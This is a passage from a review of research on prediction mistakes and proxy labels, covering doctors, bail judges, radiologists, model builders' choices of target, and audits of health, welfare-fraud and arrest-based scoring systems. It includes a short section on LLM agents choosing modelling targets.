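To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a second model that predicted risk from symptoms alone. The full model already includes symptoms, so the second one should not help predict whom doctors test once the full risk is known, but it did. Patients in the top quarter of symptom-based risk were 5.26 points more likely to get a test than others with the same full risk. For a model based on demographics such as age and sex, the difference was 0.78 points. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which stand out less.

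Doctors may also overweight symptoms that are representative, or typical, of a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured how representative a symptom is with this ratio:

share of patients with a blockage who have the symptom ÷ share of patients without a blockage who have it

A symptom can be much more common among patients having a heart attack than among other patients, even if few of the people who have it are having a heart attack. Suppose 5 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, and chest pain affects 3 of those 5 and 60 of the other 995. Chest pain is then about ten times as common among the heart attack patients as among the others, but fewer than 5% of the patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A doctor who confuses the two figures will order too many tests.

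Nine of the 16 symptoms examined had a ratio above 1. Adding a model based only on those nine left the model based on all symptoms with no significant effect. Patients with the highest risk according to the nine symptoms, about 7% of the total, were 16.2 percentage points more likely to get a test than their full risk warranted. This suggests that doctors respond mainly to how typical a symptom is, and less to how noticeable it is.

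Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive. The hospital recorded only the main symptom, so the doctor may have known about others. A doctor may also want to avoid blame or a lawsuit for missing a textbook case, which would be a different goal rather than a mistake about risk. The check on patients' later health supports the finding that doctors miss high-risk patients, but it can't show why they test so many people with chest pain.

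### Could any goals explain a judge's decisions?

The problem of unknown goals is harder for judges. Most people agree that a doctor should find heart attacks, but judges may reasonably differ over how many missed hearings are as bad as one unnecessary detention. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) therefore tests whether any preferences within a broad class, combined with any private information, could justify a judge's decisions.

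The test assumes that a judge releases defendants whose risk is below some cut-off and detains those above it. The cut-off can vary with certain characteristics, such as age, because a judge may prefer to be lenient with young people. Other facts, such as past missed hearings, can affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Among defendants of the same age, the decisions then have to satisfy this condition:

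highest missed-hearing rate in any group of released defendants ≤ lowest upper limit on that rate in any group of detained defendants

Here, a group means defendants who also share the other recorded facts. Private information can't excuse a violation, because a judge who uses it well will still release people whose average risk is below the cut-off and detain people whose average risk is above it.

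Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have missed a hearing, so Rambachan uses more lenient judges to set an upper limit. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of 100 defendants with light records, and 8 of those miss a hearing. Even if all 5 detained defendants would have missed one, the total is 13. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 60, of whom 5 miss a hearing, so at most 8 of the 40 detained, or 20%, would have missed one. If 45% of the defendants with heavy records whom the same judge releases miss a hearing, the judge is detaining safer people and releasing riskier ones. Whatever level of risk the judge thinks justifies detention, the judge could do better by releasing some of the detained defendants with light records and detaining some of the released defendants with heavy records.

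This works only with both assumptions. If every recorded fact could affect a judge's preferences, each group could have its own cut-off, and some set of preferences would fit almost any decisions. Without an assumed limit on the risk of detained defendants, a judge could always have had perfect private information about them. Rambachan proves that systematic mistakes can't be identified without such restrictions.

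### Bail decisions in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. These judges decided 243,118 cases, which the courts assigned almost at random within each court and shift. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found that 20% to 32% of the judges made systematic mistakes, depending on whether the researchers allowed race, age or a felony charge to affect the judges' preferences. These figures are minimums because some mistakes are too small for the test to detect.

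The judges who made mistakes treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. The largest violations all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and the test found no violations in the middle. In one set of estimates, replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's only at the extremes improved results by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily society weighs unnecessary detention.

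Judges' partial attention to the record could explain the underreaction, but Rambachan's test does not identify the cause. Stereotypes may also play a part. Most of the largest violations involved Black defendants, and when the test allows for race, it compares defendants only with others of the same race, so a judge who prefers to detain Black defendants would not fail it for that reason alone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute more than two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to discrimination. Their measure includes accurate statistical discrimination as well as prejudice and inaccurate stereotypes, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from mistakes.

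Some goals could still explain the violations. Rambachan and Ludwig mention family circumstances, which are not in the data. For example, a single parent may be more likely to miss a hearing because they lack childcare, and a judge may be more reluctant to jail someone with young children. The judge would then knowingly release a riskier defendant.

The choice of outcome may matter even more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted a missed hearing or any new arrest as a single kind of failure, at least 64% of the judges appeared to make systematic mistakes. When they treated missed hearings, non-violent arrests and violent arrests as separate outcomes, at least 20% did. Many judges who seem mistaken under the first definition could simply care more about some failures than others.

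Even the lower figure uses missed hearings as a measure of what judges want to prevent. A judge who worries about flight might release a forgetful defendant with a long record of missed hearings, and detain someone with a clean record who has the money to leave the country. The test could count these decisions as mistakes in predicting missed hearings, although the judge was trying to predict flight. In that case, the proxy gap would be in the researchers' model and not in the judge's.

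The setting has also changed since 2013. New York reformed its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the results still apply.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a more recent study of bail decisions, gives some support to the idea that judges use simple models. It describes most of its 21 judges with small decision trees, each with at most five questions about facts such as the defendant's age, pending cases and prior revocations. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of a judge's decisions, after the researchers set aside cases they considered unexplainable. A high match is less impressive when a judge makes the same decision in most cases, since the rule "release everyone" would match 85% of the decisions of a judge who releases 85% of defendants. The judges also differed meaningfully from one another, so they can't all have been using the best rule unless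 their goals or information differed. But a simple description of a judge's decisions does not show that a more complex rule would have been better, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer did test for doctors.

### Skill and preference among radiologists

Experts can also differ because some are better at the task. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises a 2022 study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of being diagnosed from 8.9% to 12.3%.

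On average, the radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If they had differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. For example, if two radiologists each see 100 patients with the same number of pneumonia cases, the first might diagnose 10 patients and miss 1 case, while the second diagnoses 12 and misses 2. The second has diagnosed more people but found fewer of the sick ones. This is a difference in skill, because no preference between missed cases and false diagnoses can explain it.

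With further assumptions, Chan and his colleagues estimated that giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, while giving them the same preferences would reduce it by 29%. They also estimated that radiologists, on average, treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A less skilled radiologist who shares this view has good reason to diagnose more people, so making everyone use the same threshold would lead to more missed cases and worse results overall.

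The comparison depends on radiologists having similar patients. Within each location and time, patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, and their characteristics barely predicted which radiologist they got. The comparison also requires follow-up, because the researchers learn of a missed case only when someone diagnoses it later.

But low skill differs from using the wrong model. Chan and his colleagues assume that radiologists know how uncertain their readings are and adjust for it, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer's doctors don't know that they are misjudging risk. Comparing radiologists with each other also cannot reveal an error they all share. Skill may partly reflect effort, since the more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, although the reports were shorter.

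### What experts know that the data leave out

Experts can have useful private information and still combine it badly with other evidence. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, but an AI system's predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

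Bail judges seem to gain less from their private information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation did worse than the algorithm when they did so. If judges overrode it mainly because of private information, most of them should have done better than the algorithm. The remaining 10% may know something useful, or may be better at using what they know. This result, too, depends on whether the judges were trying to prevent the outcome the researchers measured.

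The evidence that experts use too simple a model is stronger for doctors than for judges. The later health of untested patients makes it hard to argue that doctors knew these patients were safe, and payment for each test can't explain why doctors left high-risk patients untested. Missing records are also an unlikely explanation, since the algorithm used facts already in the hospital's files. Limited attention, the time it takes to find those facts and too few cases to learn from remain possible explanations. For judges, the records are evidence of systematic mistakes only if the researchers are right about which facts can affect a judge's preferences and which outcomes the judge wants to prevent.

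More data of the same kind may not help. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that, for a sequence of decisions, no test can identify the better informed of two agents if nobody knows what the alternative decisions would have led to or what information the agents had. The radiologist study avoids this problem because undiagnosed patients can return with pneumonia, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing if released.

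The paper finds that the prospects improve if decision-makers have to communicate with the public. A court could apply this by asking judges to write down, before each decision, how likely the defendant is to flee and how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing for other reasons. Researchers could compare these forecasts with what released defendants did, and also check which of the two risks the judge's decisions followed.

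## Interviews and fieldwork with model builders

People who build prediction models often know that the outcome they have chosen is a poor match for the one that matters. They choose it anyway because they have data on it or because a model can predict it. The evidence for this comes from researchers who worked alongside model builders or interviewed them about past projects.

### How a question about car loans changed

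*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes fieldwork with a data science team at a large American e-commerce company. One of the two researchers worked on the team for six months in 2017 and did more than 50 interviews. Their main case is a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

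Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a lead was good for a particular dealer if that dealer could finance the person. The data scientists then had to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

They didn't have the data to do this, because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting these decisions, and meanwhile both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had. Credit scores seemed promising because dealers rely heavily on them. But CarCorp couldn't legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges, and only for about a tenth of its leads, so the teams now planned to predict the ranges for everyone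 else.

The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the business analysts suggested that the team predict only whether a score was above or below 500. But many people were in the 476–525 range, and the models could separate those above 500 from those below it only slightly better than chance. Free tax data for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

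Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of the three stand-ins matched what it stood for in 90% of cases, and the errors were independent, the credit score would match lead quality in only about 76% of cases.

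CarCorp lost its original aim when it stopped considering dealers individually. The company had started from the fact that one dealer may finance a person whom another would refuse, but a single cut-off of 500 treats all dealers alike. A business analyst later explained the project's failure by the difficulty of telling people with low credit scores apart. He didn't mention the difficulty of finding the right dealer, although he had described that problem himself. He may have come to see the substitute as the real problem, or he may have been describing the task the team was working on when it stopped.

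The change also mattered for borrowers. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, while under the cut-off, people scoring below 500 might never reach one. But matching would also have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, and the cut-off might have sent dealers people they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas report that the staff didn't explicitly debate such ethical questions. Business needs, what data they had and the cost of buying more data influenced their choices much more.

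This is one project. Passi and Barocas chose it because the changes in the question were especially visible, but they say they saw similar changes in other projects. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) also reports six months of fieldwork with a corporate team. It describes the company and the team in such similar terms that the firm is probably the same, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

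### What builders want from a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand. Each interviewee described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as choosing which hospital outcome best measures how ill an emergency patient is.

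The participants judged a possible target by five criteria:

- Validity: does it capture the construct they want to measure?
- Predictability: can a model predict it accurately enough?
- Simplicity: can they explain it to colleagues and keep the software working?
- Portability: can other schools or hospitals use the same definition?
- Resources: how much time, money and data does it require?

These criteria often conflict. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool considered a model with several targets, which might have been more valid, but dropped it because it made the software less reliable. Another participant combined several outcomes to measure how engaged students were with a learning product. The engineers and product managers distrusted this measure when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the participant went back to a single outcome they regarded as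 "hard data".

Participants were usually more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. Several had a fixed minimum for performance. One required an AUC of at least 0.7, which means the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't at least 70% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people apply the performance standard more strictly because it is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. In experiments, Chang et al. found a similar preference for qualities presented as numbers.

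### From "complications" to kidney function

One participant, a healthcare researcher, wanted to predict "health complications" from diabetes. The phrase covers several conditions, so the researcher had to choose something more specific. The researcher first chose a cardiovascular outcome, based on earlier research, but it proved hard to predict. The researcher then switched to a measure of kidney function, which was more closely related to the biomarkers available as inputs.

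The new target was easier to predict partly because the biomarkers were closely related to how the kidney outcome was defined. The model may therefore not have learned much about how diabetes progresses. For example, if doctors diagnose a kidney problem from a blood test, a model that has an earlier result from the same test can predict the diagnosis well without learning anything new.

The researcher knew about this problem and accepted it because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method. For that purpose, kidney function may have been a reasonable choice. The researcher said the problem would matter more if doctors used the model. A hospital that adopted it as a general predictor of diabetes complications could miss a patient with healthy kidneys and a high risk of heart disease. The hospital would need to know about the researcher's reservations, which a label such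 as "complications" doesn't convey.

Guerdan and colleagues call the change from heart to kidney outcomes "swapping". It is one of five strategies they identified:

| Strategy | What the builder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from an earlier project | Predict whether college grades will average above 3.0, as other admissions teams have done |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measure "work ethic" by comparing grades with test scores |
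| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predict kidney function instead of a heart condition |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better but scarcer one | Estimate reading ability from an early online lesson, then compare it with test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the label | Revise the rules for which animals count as having a disease |

Bridging comes with the best evidence because the builder has a better measure to check against for at least some cases. Refining depends on the experts involved. One participant and a vet revised the definition of a disease 20 to 30 times, partly because clinicians couldn't say in advance how to define diabetes in a dog. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. The participant would accept mislabelling in about 10% of cases.

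Composing can produce a measure that sounds more precise than it is. In the work-ethic example, suppose a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4, but the actual average is 2.9. The model treats the difference of −0.5 as a sign of poor work ethic, although an evening job or an illness could explain it. The builder found that students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, which supports the interpretation. The measure also matched who stayed in college and graduated, but this is weaker evidence because a job or an illness can also make a student drop out.

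### Knowing about the gap

These accounts differ from the causes that Naggita and Aguma list. The diabetes researcher noticed the weakness in the kidney measure and could explain it. The builder who estimated reading ability from an online lesson could also explain the weakness in that measure. When asked about ideal conditions, this builder said the team would have used test scores if it had had access to all the data it needed. One would expect this answer if the main obstacle is the difficulty of getting records, though it describes only what the builder imagines doing. Extra testing would also take up pupils' school time, which is why the builder opposed it.

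Model builders sometimes compromised for reasons other than missing data. The diabetes researcher had the cardiovascular outcome but gave it up because the model predicted it poorly. The participant who measured engagement had a fuller measure, but colleagues wouldn't accept it. More records of the same kind might not have changed either decision.

Some gaps go unnoticed at first. One participant built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results with good accuracy. The participant then realised that doctors had tested only people who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on all its patients. This problem, known as selective labels, did not show up in the accuracy figures. The team couldn't find a solution and ended the project. The participant later learned of a statistical method from medical research well suited to the problem.

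The interviews probably overstate how often builders know about the gap. Participants could describe only the flaws they had noticed, and someone looking back on a project may remember an accidental choice as a deliberate compromise. Guerdan and colleagues also recruited people from their own professional networks and required training or experience in education or healthcare. Less experienced builders may miss more problems. Fifteen interviews can show that people knowingly choose imperfect labels, but not how common this is, and the evidence for some of the strategies comes from one or two cases. The researchers also didn't interview the doctors and teachers who would use the models, so they couldn't check whether the builders had understood what those people wanted.

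### When an AI system builds the model

Model builders increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to write their code, and may also let them choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested how 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic make this choice. In one task, a child-welfare hotline needed to know which children would be at high risk if nobody investigated, but the data recorded whether someone reported the child again within six months. Some families in the data had already been investigated and might have received help, which could have lowered their recorded risk. Tal's example of the asthma patients has the same problem.

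An investigation can change the outcome that a child-welfare model is meant to predict. A model builder can deal with this by training only on cases that nobody investigated. This works if the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome, and if there are comparable uninvestigated cases for every kind of child. When the request described the data and the general setting but not the intended target, models tested in August 2026 never used a suitable method for the child-welfare task. Newer models, tested in September, used one in 23% of their answers. The figures were 0% and 2% on a similar healthcare task, and 20% and 78% on an employment task. The employment figures may be higher because the models' training data included research on that well-known dataset.

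When the request briefly described how the decision affects the outcome and how people would use the predictions, the newer models used a suitable method in 448 of 450 answers across the three tasks. They could write the right code, but usually did so only when given this description. Without it, 57% of their child-welfare answers mentioned the problem in the text but didn't fix it in the code. Most of these answers also said that the predictions didn't show the risk without an investigation. A user who runs the code without reading the text would miss these caveats.

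People may also accept an AI system's choice of target too easily. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which researchers instructed expert analysts' AI agents to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure. Because the choice was random, the analysts' own views can't explain such a high rate. A different agent might have suggested a different measure. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that 150 AI agents given the same financial data and research question differed substantially in which measures they used.

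### Whether to define the construct first

Researchers disagree about how to improve the choice of target. Jacobs and Wallach want model builders to make their assumptions about a construct explicit and test whether the measure captures it. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set out steps for doing this when evaluating AI systems: explicitly defining a broad concept, building an instrument to measure it, and applying the instrument to individual cases. They complain that practitioners tend to skip the definition.

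An explicit definition separates two questions that are easy to confuse. *Position* (2025), a later version of the same argument, points out that people can ask whether the definition reflects what they want and whether the instrument measures what the definition describes. More people can then discuss the first question. A car dealer, for example, could say what makes a good lead without knowing anything about machine learning.

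Guerdan and colleagues object that this approach assumes builders can collect data to fit their definition, when most have to reuse data collected for another purpose. They oppose requiring builders to settle on a target before training a model, because builders often discover what the data can support only by working with it. They compare this requirement to "blindfolding the bricoleur" and support their argument with examples of failed top-down planning in cities and software development. These examples are suggestive at best, since they don't show which approach produces better labels.

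Their own proposal still requires some top-down planning. They found that in several projects, builders had lowered their standards of validity to get better predictions or a simpler model. To prevent this, they suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before starting. But a team can't set a minimum for validity without saying what the target is supposed to capture. Builders could therefore define the construct first and choose the label after exploring the data, which would address much of the concern on both sides.

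The interviews don't show that improvised targets are better than planned ones, because the study has no comparison group and much of the evidence that the projects succeeded comes from the people who built them. Zhang and Coston's results somewhat support specifying the target early, since 99% to 100% of answers used a suitable method when the request stated the target, the main assumption and the procedure. However, the data in their tasks already contained the cases that the procedure needed.

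Tools that start from existing data can help builders find candidate proxies they would otherwise overlook. *From Research Questions to Columns* (2026) offers a test for systems that search a database for columns that could represent a construct, such as social isolation. The test scores a system by whether it finds the columns that a published study used. This makes the test objective, but it also rewards a system for repeating a study's choice even when that choice was a poor measure.

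A clear definition would have helped CarCorp notice that it could no longer answer its question about individual dealers with a cut-off of 500, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing loan decisions. The company would have had to give dealers a reason to share those.

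## Audits of systems that score people

Interviews with model builders explain why they accept a weak label, but not what happens to the people the model scores. Auditors can find that out if they have the model's scores and separate records of what happened to those people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had both for an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Their study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, is the best-known audit of a proxy label.

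### Health costs as a measure of need

The extra care included dedicated nurses and more appointments for patients with complex needs. It was expensive, so hospitals used a score to decide who should get it. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and past costs, but did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

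The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

This count includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it could understate illness among people who see doctors less often. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on diagnosis, showed the same pattern. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

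The difference arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

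The algorithm selected too few Black patients relative to their health, but a simple count of patients would not have revealed this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Because they were sicker on average, a selection based on health would have included many more.

To estimate how many more Black patients would be selected if selection depended on health, the researchers compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those selected. No algorithm could be expected to reach this figure, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance.

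A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label, and tested them on patients they had set aside. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
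|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The effect in the simulation was much larger.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they had a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

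### A mistake or the buyer's purpose

Cost was a mistaken label only if the hospitals and insurers wanted to find the sickest patients. Medicare Agent News (2019), a blog, reports that Brian Powers, one of the researchers, thought the algorithm had done very well at predicting costs, which was what its makers designed it to do. He thought the problem was that organisations then treated cost as need.

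Those organisations may have wanted to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that cutting costs was part of the programme's goal. They studied patients under risk-based contracts, which generally leave the hospital with some of the bill if care costs more than expected, and so give it good reason to care about expensive patients.

Total cost was a doubtful choice of label even for saving money. These programmes work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency care, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. A buyer who wanted savings should therefore have looked for avoidable costs. The patients picked by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, a smaller share than those picked by the model trained on avoidable cost. The share for the model trained on chronic conditions was almost the same, at 18.2%. If extra care prevents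 a similar share of avoidable costs for every patient, which the study didn't test, a buyer could have switched to a health label and given up almost no savings.

Total cost was therefore the right label only for predicting which patients would be expensive, whether or not extra care could change that. An insurer might want this prediction to set its budget. For a care programme, total cost was a poor proxy for need and a somewhat poor proxy for savings.

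The manufacturer's response suggests that it was willing to change the label. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which the test also measured. The 84% reduction also comes from an experiment on the company's data, not from hospitals that had adopted a new product.

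The study didn't name the product, but Medicare Agent News identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. Two New York regulators responded to the study with a letter calling on UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The study's numbers describe the system and its patients in 2013–2015, so they can't be used to judge the tools that hospitals use now.

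### Inaccurate claims and fraud

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faces a similar problem with benefit fraud. People who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, describes a machine learning model that scores these requests before the department pays.

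Fraud requires intent, which a claim form doesn't record. Coston writes that DWP's proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted along with fraud. Coston doesn't specify which DWP system used this label. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes a system that scores housing benefit recipients, which is separate from the advances model. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which summarises a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, states that DWP trained the advances model on past claimant data and fraud referrals to flag claims that could contain fraud or error. A referral records a suspicion, so it doesn't establish intent either.

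Honest mistakes matter when a model that predicts inaccurate claims is used to find fraud. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent in each of two groups. Another 2% contain honest mistakes in the first group and 6% in the second, perhaps because the second group's members have more complicated circumstances or find the form harder to read. A model that predicts inaccuracy correctly will give the groups average risks of 3% and 7%. If the department treats these as risks of fraud, it will suspect the second group more than twice as much as the first, although both have the same fraud rate.

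Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's own analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, and a caseworker reviews each flagged claim. The label did not necessarily cause these disparities. Some groups may make more mistakes, some may commit more fraud, or staff may have referred some more readily in the past. To separate these explanations, the department would need to know which inaccuracies were deliberate and how often unflagged claims are inaccurate.

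The department's figures also leave the size of the problem unclear. DWP provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that fraud and error on them came to between £0 and £60 million, without separating the two. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model's correct flags led to about 2,300 rejections a year, or less than 0.2% of applications.

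The average advance is worth about £570, so 2,300 rejections would save about £1.3 million a year. The model could save more if fraudulent requests are larger than average, or if it deters people from making them. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. The number of rejections isn't enough to test this claim, because it doesn't measure deterrence or separate the model's effect from that of other controls.

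DWP says it has to tackle both fraud and error, and here too the label suits one purpose better than the other. Predicting inaccuracies is reasonable if the department wants to correct payments, but the gap appears when someone reads the same score as a sign of dishonesty.

### Arrests and offences

Tools that predict reoffending usually predict a new arrest, because nobody has a full record of offences. In 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues examined race and the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes. Coston cites them as questioning whether arrest measures offending equally well for people of different races.

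In a widely used version of the data on defendants scored by COMPAS, 39% of white defendants and 52% of Black defendants have a recorded reoffence (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*).

Suppose police arrest only people who have offended. If they are equally likely to arrest offenders in both groups, the difference means that about a third more Black defendants reoffended. If both groups reoffended equally often, police were about a third more likely to arrest a Black offender. Any mixture of the two is also possible, and the arrest records would look the same in every case.

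More arrest data can't settle the question, because each new record has the same ambiguity. Researchers would need another source, such as victims' reports or surveys that ask people about their own offences, and these also have errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions. The estimated gap between arrests and offences depends on an assumption about policing, whereas the health auditors could compare costs with blood tests.

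### Why accuracy tests miss the gap

As before, let Y* be the target that the decision-maker cares about and Y the recorded outcome. The error of a prediction f then has two parts:

Y* − f = (Y* − Y) + (Y − f)

Ordinary accuracy tests measure only how well a model predicts the proxy. They don't measure the gap between the proxy and the intended outcome, which stays the same however accurate the model becomes. If Black patients have lower medical costs than equally ill White patients, even a perfect prediction of cost will understate how ill the Black patients are. The health algorithm passed a fairness test based on cost because patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs, whatever their race.

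Comparing products doesn't reveal a problem with a proxy if everyone uses the same one. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used health algorithms, including the one in the study, by how well they predicted cost. A company that had trained its algorithm to predict health instead would probably have scored worse.

Tests against a recorded outcome can reveal other faults. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In an outside test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The model predicted the recorded outcome poorly, which would have been a fault even if the label had been perfect.

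### Coston's test step by step

Coston's test doesn't require a record of the intended outcome. It compares how well a model predicts a permissible outcome, such as good grades, and an impermissible one, such as gender or race:

1. The auditor sets aside some of the data and uses it to convert the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. The same score might become a 60% chance of good grades and a 45% chance of being a woman.
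2. For each remaining person, the auditor calculates the error for each outcome. One option is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a student with those probabilities gets good grades and is a woman, the losses are 0.51 and 0.80.
3. The auditor subtracts the permissible loss from the impermissible one. Here the difference is 0.29, so the score predicted her grades better than her gender.
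4. The auditor ranks all the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks, counting those of negative differences as negative. A high total is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcome better.
5. If a total this high would be unlikely for a model that predicted the impermissible outcome at least as well, the model passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor instead ranks all the outcomes for each person by loss, from best predicted to worst. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome's average rank would be 2.5 if all four were interchangeable. The auditor shuffles the losses within each person many times to see how often chance produces an average rank at least as high as the real one. An auditor who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes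 needs a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

In Coston's law school data, the model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which, compared with the three permissible outcomes, was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A version trained to hide race did not pass either.

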